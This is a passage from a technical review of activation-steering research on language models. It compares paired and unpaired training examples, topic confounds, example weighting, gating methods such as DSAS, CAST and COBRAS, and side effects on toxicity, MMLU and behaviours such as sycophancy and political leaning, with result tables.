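*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the pattern this arithmetic predicts, using paired data. As the number of pairs grew, the average difference between positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved. Vectors from few pairs worked best at low strengths, while those from many pairs kept improving at higher strengths and reached a higher strength before text quality collapsed. The published curves are for one behaviour, a vegan persona.

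Steering seems to need only a modest number of examples. Two of the studies used pairs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), vectors from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, but those from 200 to 500 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another (1 means the same direction). In *VSPO* (2026), the benefit began to level off after 100 to 150 examples. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which counts its examples by class instead of by pair, steers reasoning models that often fail to finish after developers have removed many of their weights. In one such model, steering raised the share of coding-test runs that finished from 34.2% to between 53% and 58%, whether the vector came from 50 examples per class, 100 per class or the full set.

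An appendix by Rodríguez and colleagues contains the most detailed test with unpaired data. They repeated their 2025 comparison with 1,024 toxic and 1,024 non-toxic Jigsaw comments instead of 32 of each. The table shows the results with 32 comments per set, then with 1,024.

| Model | Measure (%) | Unsteered | CAA, every layer | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Toxic on TET | 23.1 | 5.8 → 6.7 | 18.2 → 15.5 | 13.9 → 11.6 | 12.7 → 12.6 |
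| | MMLU | 61.0 | 37.7 → 53.4 | 60.9 → 60.7 | 60.1 → 59.8 | 60.0 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic on TET | 13.4 | 2.4 → 3.2 | 7.2 → 2.7 | 7.8 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
| | MMLU | 53.0 | 26.9 → 46.4 | 52.8 → 52.0 | 52.4 → 52.4 | 52.2 → 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Toxic on TET | 18.6 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 15.2 → 10.7 | 11.1 → 9.4 | 12.1 → 9.5 |
| | MMLU | 48.3 | 23.1 → 23.7 | 48.5 → 48.2 | 47.7 → 47.7 | 48.1 → 48.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Toxic on TET | 25.2 | 9.3 → 11.2 | 20.7 → 18.2 | 16.0 → 13.6 | 15.4 → 13.9 |
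| | MMLU | 74.3 | 48.6 → 68.6 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |

The larger sets changed CAA's results the most. On Gemma and the two Qwen models, they restored 16 to 20 points of MMLU accuracy, while toxicity rose by no more than 2 points. Much of the damage that CAA did to these models with 32 comments therefore probably came from noise in the vector. Noise can't explain all of the damage, because DeepSeek-7B still produced gibberish and Gemma was still almost 7 points below its unsteered score. Overcorrection from editing every layer would explain damage that remains however many examples are used.

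With 1,024 comments, LinEAS lost most of its lead. On Gemma, ITI had lower toxicity, lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than LinEAS, though the difference on TET was within the spread. On the other three models, Linear-AcT and LinEAS were about level. Rodríguez and colleagues' own numbers contradict their caption's claim that LinEAS reduces toxicity on TET far more than all other methods. LinEAS also used ten times as many training steps on the larger sets, so its results don't isolate the effect of the extra data. Reinforcement learning improved as well, leaving 2% to 5% of continuations toxic on TET, compared with 3% to 8% with the smaller sets.

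No published experiment seems to compare paired and unpaired examples for steering the same behaviour. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) gives the usual reason for pairing, that comparing matched alternatives reduces the influence of content, but stating this reason does not show how much pairing helps.

In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) compared 32 and 1,024 examples on TruthfulQA, where the true and false answers respond to the same questions. Using the larger sets changed the MC2 score by at most half a point with Linear-AcT and LinEAS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The shared questions may have made 32 examples precise enough here, although 32 unmatched toxic comments were not. But truthfulness and toxicity differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the matching contributed.

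### Topic and style in the steering vector

Suppose the toxic examples come from forum quarrels and the harmless ones from discussions among encyclopedia editors. One activation tracks hostility and a second tracks how much a text is about editing an encyclopedia. Their averages are $(4, 1)$ for the quarrels and $(1, 5)$ for the discussions, so the difference in means is

$$(1, 5) - (4, 1) = (-3, 4).$$

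The −3 component is the edit the developer wants. The 4 component pushes every text, including recipes and love letters, towards encyclopedia editing and doesn't reduce hostility. It also increases the edit's length from 3 to 5, so if the developer limits the length to 3 to protect the model's other abilities, hostility falls by only 1.8 instead of 3.

Collecting more examples of the same kind would not correct the error. With unit variances, going from 32 to 3,200 examples per set lowers the standard error of each number from 0.25 to 0.025, but the second number would still approach 4 instead of 0. Polite rewrites of the forum quarrels would remove the error, because their average would be about $(1, 1)$ and the difference would be $(-3, 0)$. The topic would also cancel out without pairs if both sets contained forum posts and encyclopedia discussions in the same proportions. Drawing both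 sets from Jigsaw avoids the crudest version of the problem because all the comments come from Wikipedia, but toxic and harmless comments may still differ in length or subject.

Linear-AcT and LinEAS have the same weakness. They align every activation whose distribution differs between the sets, whatever the reason for the difference.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested confounding directly with unpaired data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a wide range of subjects, and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups. They built two equally sized versions of the training data, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. A language model gave each steered answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept,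 relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Training data and edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Natural mix, mean shift | 0.565 |
| Skewed topics, mean shift | 0.306 |
| Skewed topics, mean shift with the topic direction deleted | 0.583 |
| Skewed topics, the researchers' own method | 0.543 |

The skew cut the score by almost half. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so most of it was topic. Deleting that direction restored the score, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. The deletion subtracts the part of the vector $\delta$ that lies along the topic direction $u$ (a vector of length 1):

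$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - u\,(u \cdot \delta).$$

In the example above, $u = (0, 1)$ and the deletion turns $(-3, 4)$ into $(-3, 0)$. The deletion requires the developer to know what the confound is, and often they won't know.

The researchers' method, contrastive covariance steering, doesn't need topic labels. It looks for directions in which the target concept's examples lie far from the average of all concepts while the examples of other concepts stay close to it. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions. If $S_t$ is the matrix that records how the target's activations spread around the common average, and $\bar S$ is the average of the same matrix over the other concepts, the method uses the leading eigenvectors of

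$$A = S_t - r\,\bar S,$$

where $r$ sets how heavily to penalise spread in the other concepts. Applied to ordinary difference-in-means vectors, the filter alone raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The score includes fluency but no test of knowledge such as MMLU. 

The filter works best when there are other concepts to compare with, and adding 5 to 10 concepts brought most of the improvement. A developer with only a toxic set and a harmless set has fewer ways to tell topic from behaviour. Two sets may still give some benefit, since on TruthfulQA the method raised Gemma 2 9B's combined score for truth and informativeness to 92.2, compared with 84.8 for CAA.

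*Disentangling Steering Vectors* shows that an unpaired vector can contain more than one concept even when a large sample makes the average precise. The researchers subtracted the average activation on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, from the average on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, using more than 6,500 training examples from each. When they split the vector into parts and steered with each one separately, the parts had distinguishable effects on the output.

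### Pairs can be confounded too

Matching helps only if the paired examples differ solely in the target behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists pairs that don't meet this condition. For formality, it pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The medium and the reader change along with the formality, so averaging over many such pairs would keep all three differences.

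Even tightly matched pairs don't guarantee reliable steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The examples in each pair differed only in the answer letter, as in the original CAA pairs, and the researchers randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the letters should have cancelled out. Yet steering worked much better on some datasets when the wanted answer was A, and on others when it was B. When the options were "Yes" and "No", it tended to work better towards "Yes". Balancing the examples can remove a letter from the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally well to both letters. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

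Braun and colleagues found similar problems on 36 of these datasets, using 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors made from this many pairs were nearly identical, so a lack of data can't explain the failures.

They also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors from the same questions but different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. So even when one set of examples gives a precise estimate of a direction, other directions can also steer the behaviour.

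Two measurements predicted which datasets would work. One was the separation between the two groups of activations, and the other was whether the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. A developer with unpaired data can't use the second, because it requires pairs.

### Giving some examples more weight

An average treats a mildly rude comment and a violent threat as equally good examples of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues instead weight each example by its estimated influence on the concept. Their 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments are unpaired, but the weights depend on a separate set of matched texts:

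1. Write neutral openings, each with one continuation that contains the concept and one that doesn't. For giraffes, an opening about seeing something "elegant" and "tall" continues with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud".
2. Find the average change to the model's weights, $q$, that would most quickly make the first kind of continuation more likely relative to the second.
3. Score every example $m$ as
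$$I_m = -q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_m,$$
where $g_m$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on that example. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly a change in the weights would affect predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.
4. Turn the scores in each layer into positive weights that add up to 1, and fit Linear-AcT or LinEAS to the weighted examples.

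An example scores high if learning from it would strengthen the concept without changing much else. For detoxification, the researchers weight the toxic comments. The table shows results at full strength, with toxicity measured by a classifier.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | Linear-AcT, weighted | LinEAS | LinEAS, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic on TET (%) | 13.3 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
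| | WikiText perplexity | 32.3 | 32.4 | 51.6 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| | MMLU (%) | 55.0 | 52.4 | 43.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Toxic on TET (%) | 23.2 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| | WikiText perplexity | 24.2 | 26.1 | 34.7 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| | MMLU (%) | 56.2 | 51.7 | 27.6 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

Weighting made Linear-AcT much more harmful to general capability. On Llama, it lowered MMLU accuracy almost to the level of guessing while reducing toxicity by 0.7 points. LinEAS kept its MMLU accuracy with weighting, but toxicity on TET fell by less than one point on either model. Weighting helped more in another of the paper's toxicity tests, where a language model judged 1.8% of Gemma's outputs toxic with weighting and 9.5% without it.

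Part of any gain from weighting the examples may come from a stronger edit rather than a better direction. Suppose an activation is 2 on a mild toxic comment and 6 on a severe one, and averages 1 on harmless text. With equal weights, the toxic average is 4 and the mean shift is 1 − 4 = −3. If the severe comment has three quarters of the weight, the toxic average rises to 5 and the shift becomes −4. An unweighted edit at a higher strength would produce the same shift. Dixon and colleagues suggest that future work compare the methods at equal perplexity or capability, which would settle whether strength explains part of the gain.

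### Examples from the model's own training data

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose taking the examples from the model's fine-tuning data. They studied refusal of requests and built difference-in-means vectors from seven datasets, with 128 unpaired examples per class. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how often a vector could change the model's response in the intended direction at some steering strength. Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, had trained on three of the datasets. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a control because, as far as anyone knows, it had trained on none of them.

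| Dataset | In Tülu's training data | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The choice of dataset clearly matters, since the method and the number of examples were the same throughout. The case for using the model's own training data is weaker. Tülu had trained on the best dataset, but HH-RLHF scored higher than the other two it had trained on. The two halves of CoCoNot give the cleanest comparison, and they scored almost the same. The same three datasets also scored highest, and the same one lowest, with Llama, which had trained on none of them. Some datasets therefore seem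 to provide better examples for both models for reasons other than being in the training data.

For models with undisclosed training data, Bodin and colleagues tried to identify likely training examples from signs such as how well the model predicts them. Vectors from the examples ranked most likely were competitive with vectors from random subsets of the same size on Tülu, but worse on Llama.

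## Steering only where it is needed (2024 to 2026)

Most steering methods apply the same edit to all text, harmful or not. The two usual measures of damage to general capability, Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy, use almost entirely harmless text, so nearly all the damage they record comes from steering text that didn't need it. When Makarov steered Gemma 2 2B and Granite-3.1-2B on 3,000 non-toxic prompts, every edit raised output perplexity by 23% to 37% at a strength of 3.

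A gate is a rule that sets how much of an edit to apply, depending on what the model is processing. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen chat model, which then refused a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro. With a gate that applied the vector only to harmful requests, the model answered, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

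### DSAS: a separate strength for every token

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) adds a gate to an existing steering method. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train it on a source set and a control set, and use the target set only to fit the edit itself. For toxicity, they took 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic target sentences and 32 other non-toxic control sentences from RTP, with no matching between them. The procedure is:

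1. Run the model on the source and control sentences. In each layer to be steered, average the activation vectors over the tokens of each sentence.
2. Reduce these averages to the five directions in which they vary most, and train a logistic classifier to tell source from control.
3. When the model runs, apply the classifier to the activation vector $t$ of every token. Its output is $h(t) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot t + b)$, where $\theta$ and $b$ are the learned weights. It is near 1 for activations that resemble the source set and near 0 for those that resemble the control set.
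4. Mix the original activation with the steered one, $T(t)$:

$$t \leftarrow \big(1-h(t)\big)\,t + h(t)\,T(t).$$

Suppose two tokens each have an activation of 5, which the ordinary edit would lower to 3. With the gate, the activation for the token with $h = 0.05$ becomes 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9, so it barely changes. For the token with $h = 0.9$, it becomes 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, close to the full edit.

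The classifier learns from sentence averages because the labels apply to whole sentences, and a toxic sentence may begin harmlessly. On Gemma 2 2B, the gap between individual toxic and non-toxic tokens is 2.84 times the gap between sentence averages. An edit fitted to averages is therefore too weak for toxic tokens, and DSAS works better at strengths above 1. Higher strengths also increase the effect of the classifier's mistakes. At a strength of 2, a token with $h = 0.5$ moves as far as it would under an ungated edit at a strength of 1.

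Developers can't fold a gated edit into the model's weights, because the edit depends on the text. But the extra computation is small. On Qwen 2.5 7B, generation took about 2% to 6% longer with the gate than with CAA alone.

### Less toxicity within the same limits on damage

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added DSAS to CAA, ITI and LinEAS, all applied to attention outputs, and compared the results with three other gated methods. The table gives toxicity on TET (%), Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy (%). For each method, it shows the lowest toxicity reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value.

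| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
| CAA | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 / 14.0 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.0 / 72.7 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 / 14.1 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.9 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
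| LinEAS | 9.8 / 14.0 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.8 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 / 14.3 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.5 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 73.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 14.0 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 14.9 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 11.0 / 72.1 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 14.2 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 15.3 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 11.1 / 72.7 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, by between 18% (LinEAS on Qwen 7B) and 65% (LinEAS on Gemma). Perplexity and MMLU accuracy barely improved, because the selection rule allows a method with a better trade-off to steer more strongly. However, the trade-off curves show that at any given level of toxicity, the gated versions generally had higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity.

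The gate can't fix an edit that severely damages the model. When the researchers applied CAA to the MLP outputs of Qwen 1.5B, toxicity was 0%, but perplexity was above 100 and MMLU accuracy was below 25%, with or without DSAS.

They also trained the gate and the LinEAS edit together. This needs a penalty for changing the activations of control sentences, since otherwise the gate opens for everything and the result is ordinary LinEAS. In one test on Qwen 1.5B, toxicity was 12.4% with a penalty weight of 1 but 23.1% with a weight of 50, close to the unsteered 25.5%. Joint training gave the lowest toxicity of any method on Gemma, 0.91%, but on Qwen 7B it did no better than LinEAS without a gate.

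### Damage that the usual measures miss

If a gate never opened on harmless text, perplexity and MMLU accuracy would stay at their original values however destructive the edit was. The model could answer every abusive prompt with gibberish, which a toxicity classifier would rate as non-toxic, and neither measure would show the damage. Evaluating a gated method therefore also requires testing how well the model writes when the gate is open.

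In an example from the DSAS paper, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, a topic they chose to avoid printing offensive text. They used 32 sentences about bananas as the source set, 32 refusals as the target set and 32 sentences about other things as the control set. Without a gate, CAA turned a story about an old man in a forest into a programming question. When DSAS gated CAA, the story continued normally even at twice the strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, CAA with DSAS removed the bananas and continued with nonsense, including "He lives in the file" and some stray numbers. With LinEAS and DSAS, the model did better and wrote about apples, pears and oranges.

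### CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer

Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) uses one vector to detect a kind of prompt and a second to change the model's behaviour. If the prompt's activations are similar enough to the first vector, CAST adds the second at full strength. To detect harmful requests, the researchers used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and a randomly drawn harmless instruction for each, so the sets are unpaired in practice. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the released program checks for similarity only once, while the model processes the prompt.

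MERA makes the smallest change that brings a probe's estimated probability of unwanted behaviour down to a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.3, MERA shifts a token at 0.8 just far enough to reach 0.3 and leaves a token at 0.2 unchanged. It is closely related to ITI, which also steers with a linear probe. MERA has no separate control set.

AlphaSteer learns a matrix that turns each activation vector into its own steering vector. Fitting makes this vector close to zero for harmless inputs and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. A matrix for Gemma's 2,304 activations has about 5.3 million entries per layer, compared with about 2,300 weights for a DSAS gate.

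In the table, the best DSAS combination removes more toxicity than all three rivals on every model, but the ranking depends on which edit DSAS is combined with. On Qwen 7B, CAST removed more toxicity than DSAS did with ITI or LinEAS, and lost no MMLU accuracy. On Qwen 1.5B, AlphaSteer was slightly ahead of DSAS with ITI. A gate doesn't guarantee lower toxicity either, since plain CAA left less of it on Gemma than any of the three rivals did.

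Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with their own method, using very small training sets. They suggest that AlphaSteer overfits with so little data because it has many parameters, which seems likely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaSteer would do with thousands of examples.

### Editing only one side of a boundary

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested a simpler gate on much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. They used system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's text, to make the models dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. In the honesty scenarios, for example, the user asked about a security flaw that the model had missed in a code review.

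They trained a logistic classifier on each model's own good and bad responses. The classifier supplies both the steering direction and a boundary $m$ between the two groups. If $\rho$ is a token's position along the direction, the program leaves the token alone when $\rho$ is above $m$. Below $m$, the two gated methods differ:

- Steer-to-target-projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed position among the good responses.
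- Steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary. At full strength, $\rho$ becomes $2m - \rho$.

Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target is at 5. StTP moves tokens at 1 and 1.9 both to 5, while StMP moves them to 3 and 2.1, respectively. Both methods leave a token at 2.5 unchanged. StMP therefore hardly changes tokens just below the boundary, while StTP may change them a lot.

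On Llama, StTP, StMP and a uniform shift all recovered much of the lost behaviour. At the best layers, another language model scored honesty at about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion at about 71 to 78. The methods differed more in capability, which Herbster and colleagues measured with MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. StMP preserved capability best and the uniform shift worst. StTP was nearly as good as StMP, except that it lost capability when steering Llama towards honesty.

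This is evidence that gating also helps on models far larger than the 2-billion-parameter ones common in this field. But the researchers tuned each method for the strongest effect that kept the text coherent, rather than comparing the methods at equal honesty or compassion, so some of the difference in capability could come from how strongly each method steered the model. The examples were also paired by scenario. The classifier doesn't use the pairing, so the method could run on unpaired sets, but topic and style would then be more likely to affect the direction.

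### Several directions instead of one

Other researchers change the edit instead of adding a gate. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* argues that a concept such as harmfulness can take several forms, which may lie in different regions of activation space. Its method, CHaRS, calculates how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster, which gives every source cluster $i$ its own shift $D_i$. A token with activation vector $x$ then moves by a weighted average,

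$$d(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i, \qquad w_i(x) \propto p_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2}{\sigma\,s(x)}\Big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of the cluster, $p_i$ is its share of the source examples, and $s(x)$ is the median squared distance from the token to the centres. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how strongly the nearest clusters dominate.

In the earlier example, the toxic clusters at 2 and 6 had shifts of −1 and −3. With a small bandwidth, a token at 2 moves to 1 and a token at 6 moves to 3, which are the centres of the two harmless clusters. With a large bandwidth, both tokens move by the mean shift of −2 and end up at 0 and 4, outside both harmless clusters. The released CHaRS code is close to the large-bandwidth case, which is why it performed like Mean-AcT in Makarov's tests.

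In the October 2026 tests, Makarov's narrow-bandwidth version left less toxicity than the mean shift, but perplexity was somewhat higher and classifiers gave conflicting results for Gemma. It did little to spare harmless text, because clustering, unlike a gate, mainly changes where a token moves rather than whether it moves. Compared with the mean shift, it moved words typical of toxic comments 1% to 6% further in the main steering direction, and punctuation and function words such as "the" 11% to 17% less.

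The clustered map can also fail badly. One setting controls how widely the method spreads each toxic cluster over the harmless ones. When Makarov combined the CHaRS code's value for this setting with a narrow bandwidth, Gemma's text collapsed into repeated fragments at a strength of 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53, compared with about 0.9 for the mean shift. Perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths of 2 and 3 even though the text got worse, because loops of short words are easy to predict.

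### The least disruptive edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, ask which edit disturbs a model least while still having the intended effect. Their method, COAST, rescales the original activation vector $a$ to length 1 and looks for a new vector $x$ of the same length that solves

$$\min_x\ (x-a)^\top \Sigma\,(x-a) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad d\cdot x = \tau .$$

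Here $d$ is the steering direction and $\tau$ is the required alignment with it. The matrix $\Sigma$, computed from ordinary text, penalizes changes more heavily in directions where the model's activations are usually large. The method then rescales the vector to its original length.

Suppose $a = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the steering direction lies along the first coordinate, and the required alignment is 0.6. Rotating $a$ towards the steering direction gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$. If we weight squared changes to the second coordinate ten times as heavily as changes to the others, the weighted sum is 0.53. Keeping the second coordinate at 0.6 and lowering the third to about 0.53 gives the same alignment with a weighted sum of 0.43.

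On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues report up to 20% higher accuracy than ActAdd at the same steering success. Each benchmark was shortened to 100 questions.

However, most of this gain probably comes from preserving the vector's length rather than from finding the direction that least harms general capability. Simple rotation (Slerp) also preserves the length and did almost as well. Average accuracy was 65.7% with COAST and 66.0% with Slerp on Llama-3.1-8B, 60.4% and 60.1% on Llama-3.2-3B, 71.4% with both on Qwen, and 72.2% and 71.9% on Gemma-2-9B. COAST had slightly higher steering success on three of the four models. It made generation 0.9% to 4% slower than in the unsteered model.

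### When the gate misfires

Gates often make mistakes. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested theirs on 600 held-out comments, half of them toxic, and it classified 76% to 80% correctly. They also checked its values for individual tokens against human annotations of which parts of a comment were toxic. In pairs of one toxic and one harmless token from toxic comments, the toxic token got the higher value 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

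DSAS tolerates such errors because its gate is gradual. A harmless token with $h = 0.3$ gets 30% of the edit. CAST's gate is either open or closed, so a single mistake affects a whole response. In the comparison above, the best CAST gates had F1 scores of only 70% to 73% (F1 combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic). On Gemma, CAST often failed to trigger, and raising the strength couldn't help with prompts the gate had missed. Checking only the prompt can also miss toxic output, since Gehman and colleagues found that harmless prompts often lead to toxic continuations.

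Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the effect of a useless gate by adding random noise to the training activations. The gate's output settled around 0.5 for every token, so CAA with DSAS behaved like ordinary CAA at half strength. They conclude that DSAS falls back safely to the underlying method. This holds for random errors, but adding noise doesn't test what happens when the gate has learned the wrong distinction. If the toxic examples were mostly about politics and the control examples mostly about sport, for instance, the classifier could open the gate for any political text.

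Misfires matter even more if the gate also sets the direction of the edit. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) used a gate to estimate whether a logical argument was valid, then steered one way for valid arguments and the opposite way for invalid ones. CAST and an alternative gate, K-CAST, performed similarly on a Qwen model. On a Llama model, K-CAST was clearly better, raising accuracy by up to 15 points.

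### When unwanted behaviour looks like ordinary text

A linear gate works only if a boundary separates source activations from control activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering vectors are also less reliable when wanted and unwanted examples overlap, whether the overlap was measured along the difference in means, along a logistic classifier's direction or with a third linear method. A gate therefore tends to be least reliable on the behaviours that are hardest to steer.

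Toxicity is a favourable case because insults and swearwords are easier to recognise than politely worded slurs or plausible false statements. If the activations for these harder cases overlap with those for ordinary text, the gate has to miss some of them or steer some harmless text as well. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest a nonlinear classifier for cases where no flat boundary separates the two groups. That could help if a more complicated boundary separates them, but not if their activations are the same.

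### When the control set omits a skill

A DSAS gate learns to separate toxic sentences from a few dozen harmless ones. If the harmless examples include no code or algebra, training does not ensure that the gate stays closed on those inputs. Herbster and colleagues use a boundary with a similar weakness. It separates honest answers from dishonest ones, so a mathematics problem could fall on either side.

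Results on Gemma suggest this may be a real problem. With ITI, adding DSAS and doubling the strength cut the rise in Wikipedia perplexity from 1.98 to 0.42, but cut the loss of MMLU accuracy only from 4.2 to 3.4 points. With CAA, the rise in perplexity disappeared while the MMLU loss stayed at 0.8 points. This is possibly because the control sentences, which came from web text, resemble Wikipedia more than exam questions. However, the gate limited the damage on both measures with LinEAS on Gemma, and also on Qwen 1.5B. On the Qwen model, ITI and CAA also preserved more ability in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and programming with DSAS than without it, at the same toxicity.

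Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, avoid listing every skill in advance. Their method, COBRAS, moves activations towards nearby wanted examples and away from unwanted ones, and its gate closes when a prompt is unlike the examples in either set. The program compares each new prompt with a reference set of familiar ones. If $r$ is the share of reference prompts that fit the examples better than the new prompt does, the gate is

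$$g = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big\},$$

where $p$ is a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, a prompt with $r = 0.7$ gets the full edit, one with $r = 0.9$ gets half of it, and one with $r = 1$ gets none.

Dalili and colleagues then added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples, to COBRAS, CAA and two other methods. They fitted each method to TruthfulQA on Llama 3.1 8B. With the gate, accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed close to that of the unsteered model. But the combined score for truth and informativeness was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without the gate, so the gate also blocked some useful steering. A gate that closes on unfamiliar text would also block steering against unfamiliar kinds of unwanted behaviour.

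## Side effects beyond perplexity and MMLU, and the comparison with prompting (2025 to 2026)

Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy can both stay the same while a model's answers get worse, because neither test has the model write anything. For MMLU, the evaluator usually checks which of four letters is most likely. If steering lowers the probability of the right letter from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for each of the other three, the answer still counts as correct. A steered model that flatters its users, strays from the question or takes political sides could score well on both tests.

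Researchers who tested a wider range of behaviours found such side effects in most of the models they steered. Some also compared steering with the much simpler method of asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to change refusals, hallucination or bias. They then ran the steered models on 18 datasets, which also covered social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views. They compared five methods, three of which use the difference in means. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

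$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 30, the entanglement is about 22 points, whereas the plain average would be a loss of 10. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses. It also means that improvements count as side effects, so a high value shows that an edit is imprecise, which is not always the same as harmful.

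Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, with scores falling by up to 76%. Steering that changed refusal behaviour often also changed answers to simple moral dilemmas, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. These edits had passed a check for general damage, in which Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that raised the average KL divergence on ordinary instructions above 0.1. An edit can therefore leave a model's predictions on everyday requests almost unchanged and still change its behaviour elsewhere.

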